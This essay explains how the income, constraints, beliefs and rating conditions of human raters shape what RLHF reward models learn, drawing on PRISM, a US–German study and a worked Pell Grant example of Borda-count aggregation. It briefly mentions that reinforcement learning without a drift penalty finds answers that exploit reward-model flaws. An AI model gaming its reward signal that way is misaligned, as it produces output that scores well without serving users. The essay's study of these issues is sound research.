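# How people's circumstances affect what AI systems learn from human preferences

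## What does an AI system learn from human preferences, and where do circumstances enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best, and developers then adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones people picked. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tone, tact or the soundness of advice.

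The people who compare answers are called raters, whether they are paid workers, survey participants or ordinary users. They differ in income, debt, education, country, legal status, health and working conditions, and these circumstances affect which answer looks better to them. A rater who is behind on the rent and a rater with a year's savings may disagree about career advice, and both of their choices go into the same training data.

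### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first take a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet and train it on example answers, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. But good examples are expensive to write, and there is rarely one correct way to be polite or harmless, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

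The second step therefore uses comparisons. In one record that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on AI answers, a person asked who the South African president was. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. Preference data consists of records like this, each with a request, the competing answers, and the person's choice. Some raters also mark how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or a loss before training.

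Developers then fit a reward model to the records. This is usually a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for each answer, its score. The fitting relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the exponential term is e^(−1), or about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. A score on its own therefore does not measure how much good an answer does anyone.

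Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores one answer a point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picked the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when the rater picked the other. Choices the model gave a low probability therefore change the scores most.

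If 73% of choices favour A over B, every rater may lean towards A but pick B about a quarter of the time, or 73 raters in a hundred may always want A while the other 27, who live differently, always want B. The reward model fits the same gap between the scores for A and B in both cases, because the raters' situations are hidden context, meaning something that affects their choices but does not reach the model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that when developers pool many raters in this way, the result is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others on average.

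In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the language model as it was before this step. The reward model is accurate only for text that resembles what raters compared, so without the penalty, training tends to find answers that score well by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

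Direct preference optimisation is a common shortcut that trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that an answer's score can be written in terms of how much more probable the trained model makes that answer than the starting model did, plus a term that cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula makes the direct training possible. The method uses the same comparisons from the same raters, so circumstances still affect the data in the same way.

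Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. In AI feedback, a language model chooses the better answer in place of a person. Developers often give that model written principles to apply, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI, or a rubric listing what a good answer to a particular request should contain. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program to check answers and reward the model being trained when it gets them right.

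Human raters are still needed. Lambert reports that AI-made preference data performs about as well as human data in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but can repeat the same bias in every record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes both kinds of signal: training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and workers on data platforms who carry out "preference selection".

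Checkable tasks avoid the problem of circumstances, since a sum is right or wrong whoever marks it. Questions about how to live have no comparable check. Written principles mostly shift the problem to interpretation, because a model told to favour the more helpful answer still needs some idea of what helps whom. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that values written as plain text leave the language model to interpret them without an account of what a value is or how one value bears on another.

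### Five routes from circumstances to a choice

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to accept warehouse shifts that start on Monday with no guaranteed hours, or take a nine-month course that would probably lead to a steadier, better-paid job. Answer A recommends the shifts, answer B recommends the course, and a rater picks A. At least five things could explain that choice.

A rater who prefers advice A, which brings in money this week, may have different needs from someone who prefers advice B, which leads to a higher wage next year. For a person with rent due on Friday, the money this week can do more good, and A is then the better advice. The rater's choice is not an error, and it becomes a problem only when training leads the AI system to give the same advice to users who have savings.

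Constraints are easy to confuse with needs, since a lack of money produces both. Constraints limit what a person is able to do, regardless of what would do that person most good. The rater may think the course is the better option and still rule it out, because the fees are too high, a visa forbids study, or nobody else can look after an elderly parent. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* describes the economist's model of choice, in which constraints and beliefs determine which actions a person regards as feasible, and preferences then pick among those actions. The rater is still free to click on B, but advice that people in the rater's position could never follow looks like bad advice. If the course were free and held in the evening, the rater might choose B without any change in what they value.

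Beliefs and experience can also lead to A. Perhaps two of the rater's cousins finished a similar course and went back to the warehouse. The rater may have learned something accurate about the local job market that better-off raters don't know, or the cousins' outcomes may be bad luck in a small sample. Either way, figures on what graduates earn could change the rater's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this one of the easier cases to handle, because a system can in principle aim at what a person would prefer if better informed.

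Their account is less hopeful when people's circumstances have changed their values. After ten years of irregular warehouse shifts, someone who once wanted a trade may no longer want one. Philosophers call a preference that has narrowed to fit the available options an adaptive preference. A grant or a table of earnings may not change it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the new preference is no more informed or rational than the old one, so information alone does not settle which of them an AI system should serve. Such a change is not always a loss. Another worker in the warehouse may have come to care more about workmates and family than about promotion, and may be right to.

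Finally, the choice may come from the rating task and have little to do with work or training. A rater paid by the comparison, with forty more to finish, may pick A because it is shorter or came first. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that time pressure, wording and order can all shape a recorded choice, and that raters understand "helpful" differently. Some take it to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others something the user can act on. Lambert adds that an answer's opening words can sway raters disproportionately, and asks whether hours of repetitive labelling change what people prefer. Pay and deadlines are also circumstances, and they probably most affect raters who cannot afford to slow down.

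Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that raters in RLHF typically judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, and do not report their preferences as end users. Where the criterion is clear, raters' circumstances have little effect on their judgments. For example, whether a date is correct does not depend on the rater's income. But career advice has no such clear standard, so a rater deciding which of two answers is more helpful has to imagine the person asking, and is likely to draw on the lives they know.

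The recorded preference for A is the same whichever explanation is true. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a person who puts career before relationships, which looks identical in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The right response, however, depends on the explanation. If needs differ, an assistant should find out about the user's situation before advising. If a belief is false, it should supply the facts, and if the rating task produced the choice, developers should redesign the task. The Bradley–Terry model does not help choose among these responses, because it treats every departure from the scores as random, whereas the effects of debt or deadlines are systematic.

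### Choice, preference and considered judgement

A choice is an event, such as a rater clicking on A, while a preference is a comparative attitude that may or may not be the reason for the click. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the contrast as between "what do I want?" and "is X better than Y?". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list three things "preference" can mean: a disposition to choose one option, a greater liking for it, or a judgement in its favour, all things considered.

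According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences entirely in terms of choices, without reference to mental states, but economists largely did not adopt his proposal. The warehouse case suggests why. Two raters may both want a steady job above all, but choose differently because one believes the course leads nowhere and so picks A. If we had only their choices to go on, we would mistake this difference in belief for a difference in what they want.

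A considered judgement is what a person would hold after reflection, with relevant information and without pressing constraints. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgements made without distortion and excluded those made in hesitation, distress or fear. Only the person judging needs to be free of constraints, so someone with time and money to spare can reflect carefully and still conclude that a tenant with rent due on Friday should take the shifts they are offered. Hardship alone therefore doesn't prove that a choice was unconsidered.

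Considered judgements also cover more than comparisons do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry explains that people hold such judgements at every level of generality, from single cases to first principles. After a week's thought, the rater might decide that it's best to take the shifts now and start the course in spring, or that nobody should have to choose between rent and training. The rater can't record either conclusion when the only options are A and B.

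*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current methods for treating preferences, and the values that shape them, as fixed and the same for everyone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences recorded at one moment can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. However, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons plausibly do reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

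Training on considered judgements is also difficult, because someone has to decide which information is relevant and which constraints distort preferences. Edelman and colleagues argue that no one can decide this from the preferences themselves. A developer who discounts the choice of A because the rater was poor is making a judgement about poverty and good reasoning, and the rater may reject it.

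Three questions remain, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The first is what a system learns when developers train it on the preferences of people whose situations differ. Mathematics and tests of trained models can answer much of this. The second is whether the recorded choices reveal considered judgements or only what people pick under pressure. The answer depends on studies of how people decide under hardship, and on a philosophical dispute about which preferences deserve weight. The third is how much developers can correct, by collecting data differently or changing the goal of training, without replacing the raters' views with their own.

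## Who supplies the preferences, and how much do their answers differ by circumstance?

Developers get preference data mainly from contract workers, specialists, survey participants and users of AI products. The best public evidence covers survey participants, because researchers usually publish who took part. AI laboratories publish little about the people they pay.

### Where the comparisons come from

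Contract workers compare answers for a fee, often through an online platform or a data company, and follow written instructions about what counts as a good answer. Specialists such as doctors and programmers judge answers that most people could not check. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that earlier datasets often relied on small or biased samples from narrow groups of online workers and technology enthusiasts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, similarly describe the usual raters as online workers, technology workers and university students, often from rich Western countries.

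Early public datasets contain little information about the people who supplied the preferences. Anthropic released a widely used one in 2022 that records which answers people judged more helpful or less harmful. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that the dataset contains no demographic information, so a researcher can see which answer someone chose but not whether that person was a student or a pensioner.

Laboratories are no more open about the raters behind current models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that most developers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it. A model's documentation generally doesn't state where its raters lived, what they earned, how long they worked or how much schooling they had.

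Users supply preferences when they click on the better of two answers or give an answer a thumbs-up. Their advantage over paid raters is that they judge answers to their own requests. Someone who asks about rent arrears probably has them, and doesn't need to imagine a stranger's situation to judge the answer. But the users of AI products don't represent the general public. Anthropic reported in its Economic Index, a series on how people use its assistant Claude, that a country with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher use, after adjusting for its working-age population. Software development was the most common use in every country Anthropic tracked. A model trained on these users' clicks would mostly learn what people in richer countries want, and often what they want from code.

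Survey participants are also paid, but researchers usually say how much. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour in 2023 for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and paid only for the stages a person finished. A 2025 follow-up paid £12 an hour. Ali, Zhao and colleagues spent about $6,000 on 1,095 people for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), or roughly $5.50 each for a median of ten minutes' work. The same pay is worth more to some raters than to others, since £9 buys much more food in some countries.

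Quality checks narrow the pool further. Ali and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rating above 95% on the recruitment platform. They then removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving the same rating throughout. Such checks catch careless work, but they may also remove people who did the task while looking after a child or between shifts.

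### What PRISM found

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to link people's choices to who they were. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. The sample includes 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US, selected to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 national recruitments and tried to represent each region about equally.

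Each participant first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought AI should behave. They then had up to six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. They collected 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models.

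People's backgrounds predicted some of what they asked about. The researchers sorted most of the opening messages into 22 topics, then estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each one. About 11% of these estimates were statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and people from every region outside the United States asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But most clusters of similar questions came from about as varied a mix of people as a random draw would produce, and people who asked the same question still rated the answers differently.

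People's preferred models also varied by region. One of Google's models ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, one of Meta's ranked seven places lower in Asia, and one from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The regional groupings are also crude, since 94% of the participants from the "Middle East" came from Israel.

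The choice of raters still matters, as a simulation by Kirk and colleagues shows. They let 100 randomly chosen participants pick one model for everybody, then checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. When 100 white Americans picked, the average rating across the whole US sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off, which the average alone would not show. No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular one in the US sample had a 45% chance of giving a participant's favourite among the answers shown.

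Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied a different part of PRISM, the few sentences in which each participant described how an AI should behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single quality. Participants with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, 12 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty, and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. These differences are tentative because the analysis was exploratory and two people who sorted the same statements into categories agreed only moderately.

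Later researchers have disagreed about how varied PRISM is. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset, criticises it for lacking diversity of values and leaning heavily towards Western countries. The first criticism goes back to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which attributes the problem to the AI answers rather than the participants. It reports that standard methods struggled to train models on PRISM to favour particular cultural values, such as tradition or self-expression, because the competing answers were too alike. If every answer advises someone to take the warehouse shifts, a rater who would have recommended the course has no way to show it. *EpiPersona* (2026), by contrast, considers the differences between PRISM's participants large enough for research on individual preferences. Both assessments could be right, because people can differ in ways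 that choosing between similar answers barely reveals. Small differences between groups in PRISM are therefore weak evidence that the groups want the same things.

### The US and German study

Ali and colleagues reduced this problem by giving a model without safety training various instructions, such as to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so that its answers would differ. The requests all concerned gender. Between September 2024 and January 2025, 563 people in the US, 525 in Germany and seven who did not give a country each rated five answers drawn at random from the same pool. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

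In 85% of cases, people who rated the same answer on the same quality did not all give it the same score. Some of the disagreement followed group lines:

- Men rated answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than white participants did.
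- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than the youngest group did.

These percentages come from a regression on an ordered scale, so they don't mean that one group's average score was 44% higher than another's. Gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to what developers usually ask about. The result might have been different for requests about money or work.

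The researchers then trained seven small open models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated, so a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware.

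Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than white participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on it. This may be because raters who find most answers acceptable provide ratings that change a model less. Another possible explanation is the scoring, which was done by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model whose judgements agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. AI judges can lean towards one group's standards. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that 23 open models' judgements of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness came closest to those of white, college-educated raters. GPT-4o-mini was not among the 23, but a similar lean would make models trained on white participants' ratings look better. The training experiment therefore shows that the source of the ratings changes a model's behaviour, but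 it doesn't settle which group's model is more emotionally aware.

The way the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' sex did. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points compared with an untrained model, while training on only the majority view from each set of ratings cut it by 16. That 8-point difference is more than twice the gap between the models trained on men's and women's ratings.

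### Hopes and worries in richer and poorer regions

Neither study recorded income, so neither can compare richer with poorer raters. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude then sorted their replies into categories.

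Users in poorer regions more often wanted AI to create opportunities. Starting a business was an especially common hope in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, and Central and South Asia, where people described AI as a way to work around a lack of funding or staff. Learning was the main hope for 14% of users in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% overall. Users in North America and other rich Western regions more often wanted help managing busy lives. Wealth does not fully explain these differences, because financial independence was most popular in East Asia, which includes some very rich countries. Some users there linked it to supporting their parents.

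Worries also differed by region. About 25% of North American users raised jobs and the economy, compared with 18% in sub-Saharan Africa. About 18% of users in sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, more than double the North American share. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies may see new technology as a way to get ahead, or may not yet have seen AI change their own work.

The way researchers ask a question affects what people mention. Anthropic asked interviewees what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and about one in ten named financial independence as their main hope. PRISM asked its 1,500 participants how an AI should behave, and none of them asked for wealth when they described their ideal AI. Preference data records choices between answers rather than hopes, so a person's need for money may never show up in it if the requests and answers give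 them no chance to express that need.

### Why country is a poor stand-in for hardship

The interviews compare regions, but treating users in Nigeria as low-income raters and users in the US as high-income raters can be misleading. Daniel Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that in countries where few people use AI, users are more likely to ask Claude for help with programming. In countries with less education on average, users send requests that AI completes more successfully. Both patterns would be strange if these users were typical of their countries. His explanation is that early users in poor countries are probably wealthier people, who may do office work, speak English and live much like residents of rich countries.

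This is an inference from patterns of use, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring users' incomes. The way researchers recruit raters also supports it. PRISM required participants to have a laptop or desktop computer and good enough English to take part. Björkegren notes that people on lower incomes more often go online by phone, and that many of the world's poorest people speak mainly local languages or have phones with no internet access. A worker in Lagos who met PRISM's requirements may have had more savings than many American participants.

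Country averages also hide hardship in rich countries. One of Anthropic's US interviewees, a healthcare worker, was living in a homeless shelter and using AI to plan a marketing business. A comparison by region would group this person with a software engineer who wants help with email. Björkegren suggests better signs of poverty that labs could compute from their own records, including the price of a user's phone, the language of their requests, and whether they live in a city or the countryside.

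### How much disagreement do demographics explain?

People within a group also disagree, so a sceptic could accept all the group differences above and still think they matter little. Ali and colleagues found that two women, or two conservatives, often judged the same answer differently. Within each group they compared, agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

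Attempts to predict individual ratings have had similar results. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which a rater's own past ratings or values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system whose predictions of individual ratings did not improve with demographic information.

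The 2025 follow-up to PRISM tested the idea on people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 of the original participants back to compare four versions of an AI model, without telling them which was which. The first was a standard model. The second received a written description of the participant, which for some people contained only demographic details and for others also summarised their past preferences. The researchers had trained the third on all PRISM participants' choices together, and the fourth on the same choices plus a component fitted to each individual. Participants preferred the opening answer of:

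- the individually fitted model in 32% of trials
- the model trained on everyone's choices in 29%
- the standard model in 22%
- the model with a written description in 18%

The written description did not help, although much of its poor result came from shorter answers. Fitting the model to each individual added only about three points to what pooled training had achieved, and that gain was borderline statistically significant. One might expect a larger gain if individual differences were as large and stable as the sceptic supposes. But the method may have learned those differences badly, or the ratings may have been too noisy to reveal them. When participants rated and ranked the same conversations minutes apart, their favourite was the same only 69% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues also found 44 cases in the original PRISM data where one person scored an identical answer to the same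 request 15 to 90 points apart. They searched for large gaps, so their count does not show how common such gaps are.

None of these studies reports what percentage of the disagreement demographics explain. Even a reliable figure close to zero would not show that circumstances are unimportant, because demographic labels are poor measures of circumstances. Suppose that 30% of people in every demographic group are behind on the rent, and that 80% of them prefer the advice to take the warehouse shifts, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 52% of every group prefers the shifts (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%), so age, gender and ethnicity explain none of the disagreement. People behind on the rent are 40 percentage points more likely to prefer the shifts, but a researcher who never asked about rent would attribute that difference to individual taste.

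The same example shows how a large difference between groups can explain little of the variance in individual choices. A researcher who did ask about rent would find that it explained only about 13% of the variance, because many people in each group choose differently from most of their group. Knowing whether someone is behind on the rent is therefore little help in predicting their choice, but the typical choice of people who are behind is still very different from everyone else's.

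Over thousands of training records, individual quirks tend to cancel out, but a leaning shared by a whole group does not. This may be why the models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups differed measurably, even though people within each group agreed so little.

### The circumstances that researchers leave out

Researchers rarely collect the details that would test the rent example. The table lists what four of the studies recorded about people's backgrounds.

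| Study | People | Details recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | 1,500 participants born in 75 countries | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 participants, mainly in the US and Germany | Age, gender, ethnicity, politics, country of residence |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | 971 raters from earlier datasets | Age, gender, race, education |
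| Anthropic | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Country, and occupation if the user mentioned it |

None of the four includes income, debt, savings, job security, housing or caring duties. Some of the recorded details are related to these circumstances but don't capture them. Employment status can distinguish people with jobs from people without them, but not people on permanent contracts from people whose employer can cancel their shifts. Marital status doesn't show who looks after an elderly parent. Unusually, one dataset used in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) records whether raters are parents, but this would not distinguish parents with paid childcare from parents without it.

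Privacy is one reason for caution in asking participants about their circumstances. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with pseudonyms in PRISM, but warned that someone might still identify them from their conversations, some of which discussed workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Details of debts or immigration status would make identification more harmful. A few broad questions, such as whether a person could cover an unexpected bill or knows next month's working hours, would reveal much less. The answers would let researchers compare people of the same age, education and country who differ in how secure their lives are.

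## What happens when one reward model is fitted to people in different situations?

Preference data rarely records whether a rater has debts or savings, so a reward model has to give each answer the same score for everyone. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that when raters' situations differ, this score depends mainly on how often people choose an answer and can fail to reflect how much they gain from it.

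### Hidden context

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful, and some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most users get slightly better answers, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

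In the usual theory, each answer a has a utility, u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead write u(a, z), where z is the rater's hidden context. In the college example, z is family income, and information about the grant has a high utility when z is "low income" and almost none when z is "high income".

In the simplest version of their model, each rater picks whichever answer has the higher utility for them and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The reward model receives the choice without z, so it can learn only the pooled choice probability:

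P(a chosen over b) = share of raters for whom u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share for whom they are equal

The same formula covers hidden context unrelated to money, such as the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the instructions a rater received. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on real reward models. They took Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness choices and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite standard, so that the standard could not be inferred from the request. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. A model trained only on harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher in about 4% of pairs, and one trained only on helpfulness choices did so in 52%. A model trained on both kinds of choices did so in 25%, a compromise that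 matched neither set of instructions.

### The Pell Grant example in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of raters are high-income and 20% are low-income, and that the assistant can offer either essay tips or information about the grant. High-income raters gain 1 from the tips and 0 from the grant information. Low-income raters gain 10 from the grant information and 0 from the tips.

Everyone picks the answer that helps them, so the tips win 80% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model matches that figure when the tips score ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher than the grant information. The expected utility, or average benefit across all raters, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the tips and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 for the grant information. The reward model therefore ranks the tips higher, even though the grant information does two and a half times as much good on average.

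Changing the share of low-income raters affects the two measures differently:

| Low-income share of raters | Score for tips minus score for grant information | Expected utility of tips | Expected utility of grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The reward model ranks the grant information higher only when more than 50% of raters are low-income. But if q is the low-income share, the grant information has higher expected utility once 10q is more than 1 − q, which happens when q passes 1/11, or 9.1%. Between 9.1% and 50%, the reward model puts the answer that does less good on average first. If low-income raters gained 100 from the grant information instead of 10, it would have higher expected utility from about 1%, but the reward model would still rank it higher only above 50%.

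Reinforcement learning can then make the minority's preferred answer even rarer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for ideal training, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number k is larger when developers set a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model offers tips and grant information equally often. With k = 1, the trained model offers tips 80% of the time, which matches the share of raters who chose them. With k = 3, the odds in favor of tips rise from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1 (4³), and grant information appears in only 1.5% of answers, although 20% of raters wanted it.

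### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of wins against the others. When there are only two answers, the one the majority prefers gets the higher score.

The proof depends on when fitting stops. Suppose an answer wins 65% of its comparisons on average, but the reward model predicts 60%. Raising the answer's score would make the recorded choices more probable, so the fit is not finished. At the best fit, the predicted and actual averages are equal for every answer:

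average over b of 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side rises with the score r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority as well as with expected utility. In an example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in one of their proofs, raters compare three answers:

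- 60% of raters gain 10 from A, 3 from B and 2 from C
- 30% gain 0 from A, 3 from B and 2 from C
- 10% gain 0 from A, 1 from B and 2 from C

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 90% against C, for an average of 65%, so the reward model gives B the highest score. Yet a majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has an expected utility of 6, compared with 2.8 for B.

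If the developers had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers raters see. Adding a near-copy of C would widen B's lead over A from 5 percentage points to 13. Halpern and colleagues think this risk is particularly relevant to language models because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this leads a model to rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the caution that the comparison with voting is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates,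 whereas a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect more data.

Developers can also change the rule before fitting starts. According to Halpern and colleagues, many record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the dissenting choices as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, so A would rank first in the three-answer example. In the Pell Grant example, however, this would remove the low-income raters' choices from the data.

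### Why comparisons don't show how much people gain

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each rater's utility for an answer with the answer's position in that rater's ranking, then averages the positions. If a high-income rater gains 1 unit of utility from their preferred answer and a low-income rater gains 10, both answers count as "first out of two".

Suppose low-income raters gained only 2 from the grant information. They would still choose it every time, so the data and the fitted scores would stay the same. But the information's expected utility would fall to 0.4, below the 0.8 for tips, and the reward model's ranking would be right. The two answers are equally good on average when the gain is 4. A developer can't tell from these choices whether the true gain is above or below 4, no matter how many comparisons raters make.

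The problem affects every method that learns only from pooled choices. In another of their examples, raters choose between an answer that leaves everyone unaffected and one that gives half of them a gain of 3 and the other half a loss of 1. The second answer helps on average. If half gained 1 and half lost 3 instead, it would do harm on average. The raters split evenly in both cases, so any such method must give the same ranking in both and will be wrong in at least one. Halpern and colleagues point out that an even split could also come from raters who are all indifferent.

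Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling does preserve the order of expected utilities when individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. Random differences in mood might come close to meeting this condition. Differences in income don't meet it in the Pell Grant example, because utilities for the tips are never more than 0.8 from their average, while those for the grant information can be 8 from theirs. Circumstances often matter much more for some answers than for others, so the condition will probably fail on the questions where circumstances matter most.

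Some of the missing information may be available elsewhere. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer and so can flag disagreement. But a range of scores doesn't show how a gain to one person compares with a gain to another.

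### Why a careless rater looks like an indifferent one

The examples so far assume that raters always pick the answer that helps them more. Real raters are less consistent, so researchers often add a consistency parameter, β:

P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (u(a) − u(b))))

The rater chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always picks the answer with the higher utility when β is very large. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of a rater's reliability or expertise.

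The formula contains β only as a multiplier of the utility gap, so choices can reveal only the product of the two. A careful rater with β = 1 who gains 1 from the better answer picks it 73% of the time, and so does a hurried rater with β = 0.1 who gains 10. Judged by choices alone, a low-income student who badly needs the grant but is rushing through the task can appear to have as weak a preference as someone who slightly prefers essay tips.

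*Whose Preferences?*, a chapter of the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, gives a similar example from academic peer review. A senior professor with little teaching writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoctoral researcher who works 60 hours a week writes 400-word reviews at midnight. A system that treats length as a sign of thoroughness would rate the professor higher, even if the two differ only in how much time they have.

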